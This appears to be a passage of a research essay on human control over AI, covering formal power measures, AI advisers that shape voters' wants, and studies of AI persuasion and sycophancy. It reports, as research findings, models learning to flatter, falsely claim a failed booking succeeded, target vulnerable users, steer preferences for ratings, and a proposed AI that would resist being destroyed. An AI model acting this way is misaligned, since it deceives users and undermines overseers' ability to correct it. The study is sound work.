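The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 in order to favour reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With $\zeta=2$, someone who can be sure of attaining either of two goals has $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit of power. Someone with four goals, each of which they would attain half the time, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25)=0$ bits. In general, someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits.

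To combine different people's power, they use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. If $\xi=1$ and two people have one bit each, the total is $-\log_2(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=0$. If one of them drops to zero bits, the total is negative however much power the other gains. An AI with this objective therefore could not justify taking away one person's last choice by making the other a king.

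Finally, a long-term measure combines these totals over the future. It first adds up the disempowerment $D$ along one possible course of events, and then averages over all the courses events might take:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}\,\gamma_r^{k}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}[D^{\rho}].$$

Here $t$ is the present, $k$ counts the steps from now, and $\gamma_r$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant times. The positive numbers $\eta$ and $\rho$ make the AI more averse to periods when people have little power and to uncertainty. The AI favours actions that lead to a high $L$, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

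Heitzig and Potham assume very little about what people want. They treat a goal as a set of world states that would count as success, and require only that every possible state belongs to at least one possible goal. The AI models how people would act under each possible goal, but does not know or try to guess which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals because, as others have argued, these change over time and nobody can reliably infer them.

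In small theoretical models, this objective produces some sensible behaviour. The AI asks for confirmation in case an instruction was a mistake. For example, if the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does them little harm, it asks once and then obeys. It also avoids offering so many options that people choose badly.

Heitzig and Potham's AI will usually let people pause it, but it will probably stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently end its help. It would then fail Carey and Everitt's test of obedience to give people more power over everything else. Heitzig and Potham also say that it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make everyone less able to achieve their goals. They have not yet tested the approach on real people.

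Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also define power for groups. The town, treated as a single agent, has one bit of power over the piece of land because it can have either plan A or plan B. The adviser's months of advice don't change this, because the measure counts the plans the town can have, regardless of which one it has come to want.

All of these definitions test control by considering what would happen if something about the person were different. None of them requires people's actual wants to come from any particular source.

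| Definition | Holds fixed | Lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's non-obstruction | The AI's behaviour, and how a person would pursue each goal | The person's goal, and whether the AI is on |
| Harms's power | The environment, including the AI's behaviour, and the distribution $Q$ | The values behind the person's action |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | The AI's behaviour and the person's utility function | The request to shut down |
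| Non-obstruction as restated by Carey and Everitt | The AI's behaviour | The person's utility function and behaviour, provided that they stay vigilant |
| Human power (Heitzig and Potham) | The set of possible goals, and a model of how people act on each | Which goal each person has, and the state of the world |

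## Can outcomes follow people's wants while an AI is in control?

On polling day the town wanted plan B and got it. A match like this can come about in several ways, including one where an AI is in control even though the outcome depends on what people want.

### Three ways to get a match

The simplest possibility is that wants cause outcomes. The residents want B and vote for it, so the council builds it.

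Outcomes can also cause wants. Suppose the council builds B without asking anyone, and the residents grow fond of it after a year of use. Psychologists have found a similar effect with choices. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. A poll taken then would show that the residents had what they wanted, but they came to want it too late to affect the decision.

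Finally, wants and outcome can match because an AI caused both. It might persuade the residents to want B and separately alter the council's files so that B goes ahead regardless of the vote.

The counterfactual test gives the right result for the fond residents and the altered files. In both cases the council would have built B even if the residents had wanted A, so the residents had no control. But an AI that can persuade the residents to want B doesn't need to alter any files, because it can then let an honest vote decide.

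Outcomes can follow people's wants while an AI is in control if the AI sets those wants, which is called *self-ratifying control*. People's wants do determine the outcome, but the AI causes that outcome by setting what they want.

| What happened | Would the council have built A if most voters had wanted A on polling day? | Would the council have built A if the AI had aimed for A? |
|---|---|---|
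| Voters chose B with no AI involved | Yes | There was no AI |
| The council built B and residents grew to like it | No | There was no AI |
| An AI persuaded voters and altered the files | No | Yes |
| An AI persuaded voters and the vote was honest | Yes | Yes |

### The adviser's majority

The original story left open whether anyone cared which plan won. Suppose now that the adviser aims for B and is persuasive enough to produce a majority for either plan. B wins by 550 votes to 450. The council would have built A if the majority had still wanted A, which is all that the counterfactual account requires, but the adviser chose which plan the majority would want.

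There is a simple argument that the adviser controlled the result. The council took the last step, but nobody thinks it controlled the result, because it would have built whichever plan won the vote. So people attribute control to the voters instead. But these voters would have wanted either plan, depending on the advice. By the same reasoning, we should attribute control to the adviser, or to whoever gave it its aim.

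Unlike a council clerk, who only has to pass on a decision, a voter is supposed to weigh the arguments and may reject them. This difference is a good objection to the claim that any adviser who influences a vote controls it. The objection is weaker when the adviser can get a majority either way, because the voters' thinking then makes no difference to which plan wins.

### Four hundred towns

In a hypothetical set of 400 such towns, half start with a majority for A and half with a majority for B. In each town, a fair coin determines the adviser's aim, the adviser determines what the majority wants, and the majority determines the outcome. If the coins land evenly, the results are as follows.

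| Majority before the advice | Adviser's aim | Majority on polling day | Council builds | Number of towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 100 |
| A | B | B | B | 100 |
| B | A | A | A | 100 |
| B | B | B | B | 100 |

To see what the outcomes depend on, we can work out how much mutual information they share with some other fact $X$ about the towns:

$$I(X;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid X).$$

Here $O$ is the outcome, $H(O)$ is how uncertain you are about it at first, in bits, and $H(O \mid X)$ is how uncertain you still are once you know $X$. Each plan wins in 200 towns, so $H(O)=1$ bit, the same as for a coin toss.

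Let $W$ be the majority on polling day and $W_0$ the majority before the advice. If you know $W$, you know the outcome, so $I(W;O)=1-0=1$ bit. Of the 200 towns that started with a majority for A, 100 got A and 100 got B, so knowing $W_0$ leaves you as uncertain as before, and $I(W_0;O)=1-1=0$ bits. The adviser's aim, like $W$, shares 1 bit with the outcome.

A choice between two plans allows at most one bit of information. A researcher who visited these towns only on polling day would find that every town got what it wanted. If the researcher then changed the votes, the council would build the other plan. So the towns' present wants cause the outcomes, but the outcomes have no connection with what the towns wanted before.

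### Why counting possible goals misses it

Throughout the months of advice, Heitzig and Potham's measure of the town's power stays at one bit. Other measures that range over a fixed set of possible goals have the same limitation. In general they take the form

$$M = F\left(C^g : g \in G\right),$$

where $G$ is the set of possible goals, $C^g$ is how well people could achieve goal $g$ if they had it, and $F$ is some way of combining these abilities into one number. The goal that people actually have does not appear in the formula. If an AI changes that goal from A to B and leaves every $C^g$ as it was, $M$ cannot change, whichever $F$ we choose.

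Such a measure would detect some kinds of influence. For example, if the adviser convinced A's supporters that voting was pointless, the town would be less able to get A. But the measure tests only the link between wants and outcomes, so it can't show who shaped the wants.

Another test is to vary the AI's aim and see whether people's wants change with it. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short note on AI control, proposes roughly this test for an AI that has to learn what people value. The learning process is honest if people's final values don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. The adviser would fail because the majority in all 400 towns follows its aim.

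The note also describes a way to defeat the test. An AI could make people willing to agree to anything it suggests. This would be useful for many different aims, so people would end up with the same disposition whichever aim the AI had. To catch this, one would also have to check whether outcomes changed with the AI's aim.

### Covert control and free will

Philosophers of free will have discussed this kind of control for decades. Robert Kane calls it *covert nonconstraining control*. The controller arranges things in advance so that a person wants, and therefore chooses, what the controller intends. The person doesn't know about the control and meets no obstacles.

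Fischer (2000), in *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, describes a neurosurgeon who implants someone's desires and a dictator who uses brainwashing or drugs. The implanted states can include desires about which desires to act on, so requiring that people approve of their own motives doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes the standard case, in which the victim voluntarily does what the manipulator intended. Many philosophers report a strong intuition that this person is unfree, or at least much less free.

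In *Free Will*, Kane imagines a world in which God has set everyone's motives in advance, but chance still affects whether people succeed. An assassin might miss the prime minister because of a nervous twitch. He could have done otherwise, but only by accident, and he could not have *willed* otherwise. Kane thinks people in this world lack free will, because for him a person with free will is the "ultimate creator and sustainer" of at least some of their own purposes. The town's voters are better off than the assassin in that they would have got A on purpose if they had wanted it, but somebody else still settled what they would want.

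Kane uses covert control to argue that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. He says that if the causation is of the same sort, it shouldn't matter whether it began with another agent or with nature. Fischer accepts this but denies that all causation is of the same sort. He argues that when a neurosurgeon manipulates someone's brain, the process that produces the choice does not respond properly to reasons, whereas a process with ordinary causes can.

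On Fischer's view, voters might be fully responsible for choosing B if the adviser had given them good arguments that they were able to assess. But planning disputes often have good arguments on both sides, and an adviser might be able to get a majority for either plan by choosing which arguments to mention. The figures for the 400 towns would be the same. So people may be responsible for their votes even when something else controls which plan wins.

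### Walden Two

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a whole society run this way in his 1948 novel *Walden Two*, and he meant it as a utopia. Frazier, the character who founded the community on the science of behaviour, explains to visitors that its planners control "not the final behavior, but the inclination to behave". The residents do what they want to do, so they feel free and don't revolt.

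The training starts early. Children of three or four are given a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that any lick will show, and they may eat it later only if they haven't licked it. Older children who come back tired and hungry from a long walk must stand in front of bowls of hot soup for five minutes. The children learn to manage their own feelings. Frazier calls this self-control, but adds that the control "always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society".

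Frazier dismisses elections. In a passage that Education Week reprinted in 1990, he calls the majority despots and sympathizes with the minority. Someone who could design people's wants could ensure there was no minority by making everyone want the same outcome. If the adviser could raise B's support from 400 to 550, a better one might raise it to 1,000. The unanimous vote would look like a success for the town's democracy, and no one would object to the result.

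Skinner did not believe that people in this position were free. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he writes that a person feels free when doing the things they want to do, then asks, "But why does he want to do them?" He also says there that people who act because of past rewards feel free, but that it is a mistake to believe they are. Kane would agree, but he and Skinner differ over whether anyone should mind, since Frazier's answer is to design the control better.

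*What's Wrong with Walden Two?* objects to the community for a different reason than Kane does. It argues that a properly lived life has to remain open to reversals nobody foresaw, and that Walden Two promises people too much personal control. This objection would apply to any arrangement in which wants and outcomes always matched, even one with no controller. It is also harder than Kane's to reconcile with treating human control as the standard of success.

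### Power without conflict

The political theorist Steven Lukes makes the corresponding argument about politics in *Power*, first published in 1974. He criticizes two ways of studying who has power. One looks at who wins open disputes over decisions. The other also looks at who can keep other people's grievances off the agenda. Lukes adds a third dimension, in which A has power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants", so that no dispute arises. He mentions Skinner but says there are less extreme examples, since control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all shape what people want.

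Lukes was partly answering the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who thought that if everyone seemed to accept the status quo, no one could show empirically whether the consensus was genuine. Lukes objects that treating a lack of grievances as proof of genuine consensus rules out manipulated consensus by definition. A similar objection applies to the counterfactual account when we take people's present wants as given and check only whether outcomes respond to them.

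On Lukes's view, nobody has to plan this kind of power, because institutions and habits can keep challenges from arising. An adviser with a consistent bias towards one plan could likewise decide the vote in town after town, even if nobody had given it that aim.

Unlike the counterfactual account, Lukes's account also requires that A affect B in a way that is contrary to B's interests for A to exercise power over B. To apply this to people who are content, he needs the idea of *real interests*, which they may not be aware of. If plan B was better for the town, the adviser determined the outcome but did not exercise power over the town in Lukes's sense. Lukes thinks evidence can support or refute claims about real interests. But anyone who relies on such claims has to say what is good for people, and human control was appealing as a standard largely because it did not require this.

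### Moving the test back in time

Defenders of the counterfactual account could apply it to the wants people had *before* the advice, as in the test with the blue shoes. In the 400 towns, different earlier wants would not have changed the result, so this version correctly implies that the adviser had control.

Anyone who makes this reply concedes that it isn't enough for outcomes to depend on what people want at the time, and must also say which earlier wants count and why. A town that learns a site floods should be able to change its mind without losing control. Some people may also have no earlier ranking to go back to. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people form their preferences when asked for them, and favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Many residents may have had no view about the land until they asked the adviser,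 and someone who had consulted it since childhood might have few views from before they began using it.

Kane also traces people's motives back to their own earlier choices. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he said he could do no other. Kane accepts that Luther may have been responsible for the break even if those words were literally true, so long as his own earlier choices, which could have gone differently, had helped make him the person he was. Similarly, a town might have chosen its adviser after an open debate, knowing how it influenced people and free to refuse it. That would give the residents some control over what followed, but only as far as they could foresee where the advice would lead.

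### Minds that could still change

Another reply is that the voters could have changed their minds. After talking to their neighbours or reading the plans themselves, enough of them might have switched back to A on the last evening. If that could have happened despite the adviser, the town did keep some control. But this reply adds to the original account by requiring that people be able to come to want something else, as well as to get it if they do.

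It can be hard to tell whether they have this ability. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which someone monitors a person's brain and steps in only if the person is about to make the wrong choice. If the adviser worked this way, it would give neutral information as long as most voters favoured B, and start persuading them only if A took the lead.

In a town that favoured B all along, the adviser would never persuade anybody. Fischer would say the residents were the source of their own choice, and Kane agrees that a controller who never steps in does not reduce a person's responsibility. But A could not have won there, even though the outcome would still depend on how people voted and an investigator would find no signs of influence.

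### Partial influence

Real advisers won't always get the majority they aim for. Suppose the adviser succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise the majority stays as it was. With aims and starting majorities evenly split as before, and $Z$ standing for the adviser's aim, the information shared with the outcome is

$$I(W_0;O) = 1 - h\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right), \qquad I(Z;O) = 1 - h\left(\tfrac{1-q}{2}\right),$$

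where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$.

| Adviser's chance of success | Bits shared with earlier wants | Bits shared with the adviser's aim | Bits shared with polling-day wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Partial shaping leaves people with partial control, as a defender of the counterfactual account would hope. If an adviser succeeds a fifth of the time, the town's earlier wants still have far more influence than the adviser's aim. But the adviser also has some control, which the polling-day test cannot detect because it gives the same result in every row.

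A small influence on the voters can also give the adviser complete control of the result. In a town that starts with 600 votes for A and 400 for B, the adviser has to switch only 101 people to make B win, and the other 899 can keep their views. The adviser needs to switch 11 people if the town starts at 510 to 490, and 301 if it starts at 800 to 200.

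## Why would an AI trained to please people change what they want?

An AI adviser could learn to steer a town towards a particular plan without anyone telling it to, if its developers reward it in training for leaving people satisfied. Suppose residents rate the adviser out of 10 once the council has built the plan they voted for. Residents who wanted plan A and got it give a 6 because it always runs late, while those who wanted plan B and got it give a 9 because it is simple to build. The adviser can raise its ratings by giving better information, but also by talking in ways that lead more residents to want B.

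The usual method for this kind of training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different behaviours, is scored on the results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Here, training would favour advice that promotes B, even if nobody at the company had heard of the two plans. The ratings would be honest, because the residents who switched really are more satisfied. Satisfaction depends on both what people get and what they want, and training will favour changing what they want whenever that is the easier way to a high score.

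A system that optimises only for clicks can also change what people want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that what people do affects what they like, as well as the other way round. A recommender that gets someone to watch a few cycling videos may help make them a cycling enthusiast, and it will then learn from their clicks.

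### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most methods for training AI on human preferences represent them with a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world.
- $\Theta$, the possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one is written $\theta$.
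- $A$, the actions open to the AI.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ and the person to $\theta'$, if they are now in $s$ and $\theta$ and the AI takes action $a$.
- $R_\theta$, a reward function for each $\theta$, which gives the score that a person in that state of mind would give to what the AI does.

The AI can influence the person through $T$, because its action affects the person's next state of mind as well as the world. $\theta$ covers beliefs and moods as well as wants, since existing methods of learning from people's reactions can't reliably separate them. So a change in $\theta$ isn't always a change in what someone wants.

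In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it doesn't, he is his original self. The original Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

The first push therefore earns $-100$, because the original Bob reacts to it. Each later push earns 100, because the converted Bob reacts to it. After $n$ pushes the total is $-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$.

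| Steps | Total from pushing every time | Total from leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions and plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him, because pushing him increases that sum from the third step onwards.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if these numbers are right, we can't conclude that converting Bob is right because he ends up so much happier. That would require adding the scores of two different Bobs as if they were on the same scale. Having the original Bob object more strongly, in proportion to how long the influence would last, wouldn't help, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have any reason to stop.

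A second story has exactly the same numbers. Diana is slumped on the sofa, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it does, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish the two cases. So the model can show that an AI has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the change would be bad.

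### How far ahead the AI plans

Bob's case depends on the AI's *horizon*, the number of steps over which it adds up its rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. Suppose the AI's reward is the person's reactions at each moment, and it can earn more per step on average after changing the person than it ever could without changing them. Then, if its horizon is long enough, every optimal plan involves changing them.

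An AI trained to please people would change what they want because it loses reward once, while making the change, and gains reward at every step afterward. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 1 per step, the AI recovers the loss after 1,000 steps, which is less than three years for an app that somebody uses daily.

Making the AI short-sighted helps in some cases but not others. An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead does not change what Bob wants. In another example, a website can recommend either news or clickbait. A user who still trusts the site responds better to clickbait at first, but then becomes disillusioned and responds worse to later recommendations. An AI that looks one step ahead will serve this user clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will account for the lost trust and serve news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

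Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for influence that pays off late, while lengthening it removes the incentive for influence that backfires late, and no setting is sure to do both. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but by the reasoning in Bob's case, it could also reward the model for turning users into people who are easier to satisfy.

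### Whose approval counts

Bob's scores also depend on which version of Bob gives them. The next table shows three ways of adding up the scores over the same ten steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Who judges every step | Ten pushes | Ten steps of leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |

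Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use the person's present self, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

Training a chatbot on human feedback is closer to using the later self as the judge. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them. With the later self as judge, even an AI that plans only one step ahead should convert Bob, because the converted Bob will score the push at 100.

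Developers could learn what someone initially wants, fix that as the reward function, and train the AI to maximise it. This looks safer because the AI would gain nothing directly from changing the person's standards, and it would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his wants, the AI would keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them, it would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a client who approved of his own unhealthy habits of thought at the start. Asking him again a year later might not help, because by then he might ask the chatbot to keep reinforcing them.

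An AI that serves the initial self can even have a reason to change what the person wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to write poetry. He comes to hate the life, scoring it at −10 per step, but the AI keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

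Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including some that refer to how the person would have developed without the AI. Each one either rewarded, in at least one example, influence that people may not want, or was so cautious that the AI often did nothing. They assumed that everyone's reward functions were known exactly, so better measurement of what people want would not remove the difficulty.

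### Experiments on simulated people

A real system may not find or act on an incentive that exists in a model. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call tampering *learnable* if a system could get more reward by changing its users. A system *exploits* tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

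They tested this on simulated readers who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever readers saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

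The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the articles working out a reader's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing readers right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. It spent the second half showing them the left-wing articles they now liked even more. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it left centrists alone because nothing it showed them changed their preferences. A much cruder system, which recommended articles at random for a while and then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well. The tampering therefore gained the system little, but repeated training runs kept producing it.

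Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into their simulated readers, loosely following research on social media. Their experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find such an opportunity if there is one, but not how often real readers provide one.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, shows how much a recommender's score can depend on which of its users' preferences it is judged by. An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences its simulated users had at each step, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. When the researchers penalised it for shifting preferences, it scored 5.28 by the first measure and 6.21 by the second. Anyone who looked only at users' satisfaction at each step would have chosen the ordinary recommender.

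Language models came next. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it towards the replies that users liked and away from the ones they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used four settings:

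- In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage people who wanted to do things like take drugs or steal.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.
- When its booking tool failed, it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave the rest of the conversation better ratings.

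In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. The other two settings come closer to changing what people want. After failing to book a flight to New York, the model might ask whether the user was sure about going in such weather. Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, and here the model encourages the user to stop wanting a trip it can't book. The harmful-advice setting is the closest to Bob's case, but Williams and colleagues admit that it isn't realistic.

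They also varied how many therapy users would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and to behave badly only with them. That version scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with people.

Safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in the booking setting, the resulting model stopped lying and instead talked people out of travelling, which is harder to detect and increased its influence on what users wanted.

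Williams and colleagues did not test real users. They tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training. Their experiments give good evidence that models learn to game approval, but don't confirm the prediction that longer horizons lead to more influence.

### Training on real people's approval

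Since 2025, developers have published evidence from their own products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

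Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to justify releasing it. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and will block releases over such problems even if user trials go well.

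Meta ran a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They chose this reaction partly because new users who gave it more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn "Love" reactions as well as to be helpful and safe, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

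The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts than the standard one, and a moderate version received 9.7% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety in tests before release. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. People often give hearts when saying goodbye, and models that Meta trained too heavily on hearts began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is clearly gaming the signal, and it worked with little or no change in what people wanted.

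Some developers have become more cautious about this kind of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how one team improves its chatbots in production, reports that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often didn't give one to a useful clarifying question. The team now uses the predictions only as an extra score when ranking several candidate replies.

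Ranking reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how both methods affect a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn a high score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt according to

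$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the predicted approval for the answer and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreement always scores one point more than correction. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. The rate rises to 65% with $\beta=2$ and 83% with $\beta=3$. If correction scored one point more, the same training would make the model agree less. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, this process could not teach it to.

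Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available scoring models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, the models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's error. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Ranking replies by users' predicted reactions could also increase sycophancy wherever users prefer agreement.

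Some sycophancy develops before a model is trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage in the training of three small open models, using three tests. After learning from ordinary text and example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

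This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' findings, since a process that increases agreement on some questions and reduces it on others may have little effect overall. Yang and colleagues also studied training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which may encourage flattery less than the live reactions that Meta and OpenAI used. But their results mean that a chatbot's flattery is weak evidence that it learned to influence its users, because it may have picked up the habit from the text and example answers its developers chose.

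A model can also flatter people and win their approval without changing what they want. Hearts, thumbs and rates of agreement show how models behave and how people react to them, but not whether people's wants have changed. To find out whether a deployed system exploits its influence over wants, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, we would need to compare it with a copy trained on users whose wants it could not affect. Researchers can simulate such users, but no company has real customers like them.

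## How much do AI persuasion and curation change people's views and wants?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot typically moves people's support for a policy by around ten points out of 100, and most of that change fades within months. Altering a social media feed has smaller effects on what people think, and researchers often find none. These experiments involve real people, unlike the simulations that showed how AI systems could learn to influence wants. Researchers usually assign some participants at random to a persuasive chatbot or an altered feed, then compare them with a control group.

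The experiments measure different things. Asking whether a conspiracy theory is true measures a belief, and recording who signed a petition measures a choice. Asking people how far they agree that the government should adopt a policy comes closest to measuring a want, though most researchers call the answer an attitude or opinion. This measure is imperfect because a new fact may change people's answers without changing their values, as with the resident who heard about the lorries.

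### Political arguments with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Under typical conditions, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

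In the same month, *Nature* published a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points out of 100. That is small compared with the results on policies, but Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Support for a candidate is a fairly direct kind of want, although the 2–3 points measure a change in ratings rather than votes.

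Lin and colleagues also ran a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. Presumably people had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics. The town's choice between two plans for a piece of land looks more like the ballot measure.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the *Science* study, reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 people, and three of them measured agreement with UK policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten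 them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

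These effects fade, but not completely. In the *Science* study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same time. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect was small, but it came from a single chat of about 15 minutes.

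### Why the models are persuasive

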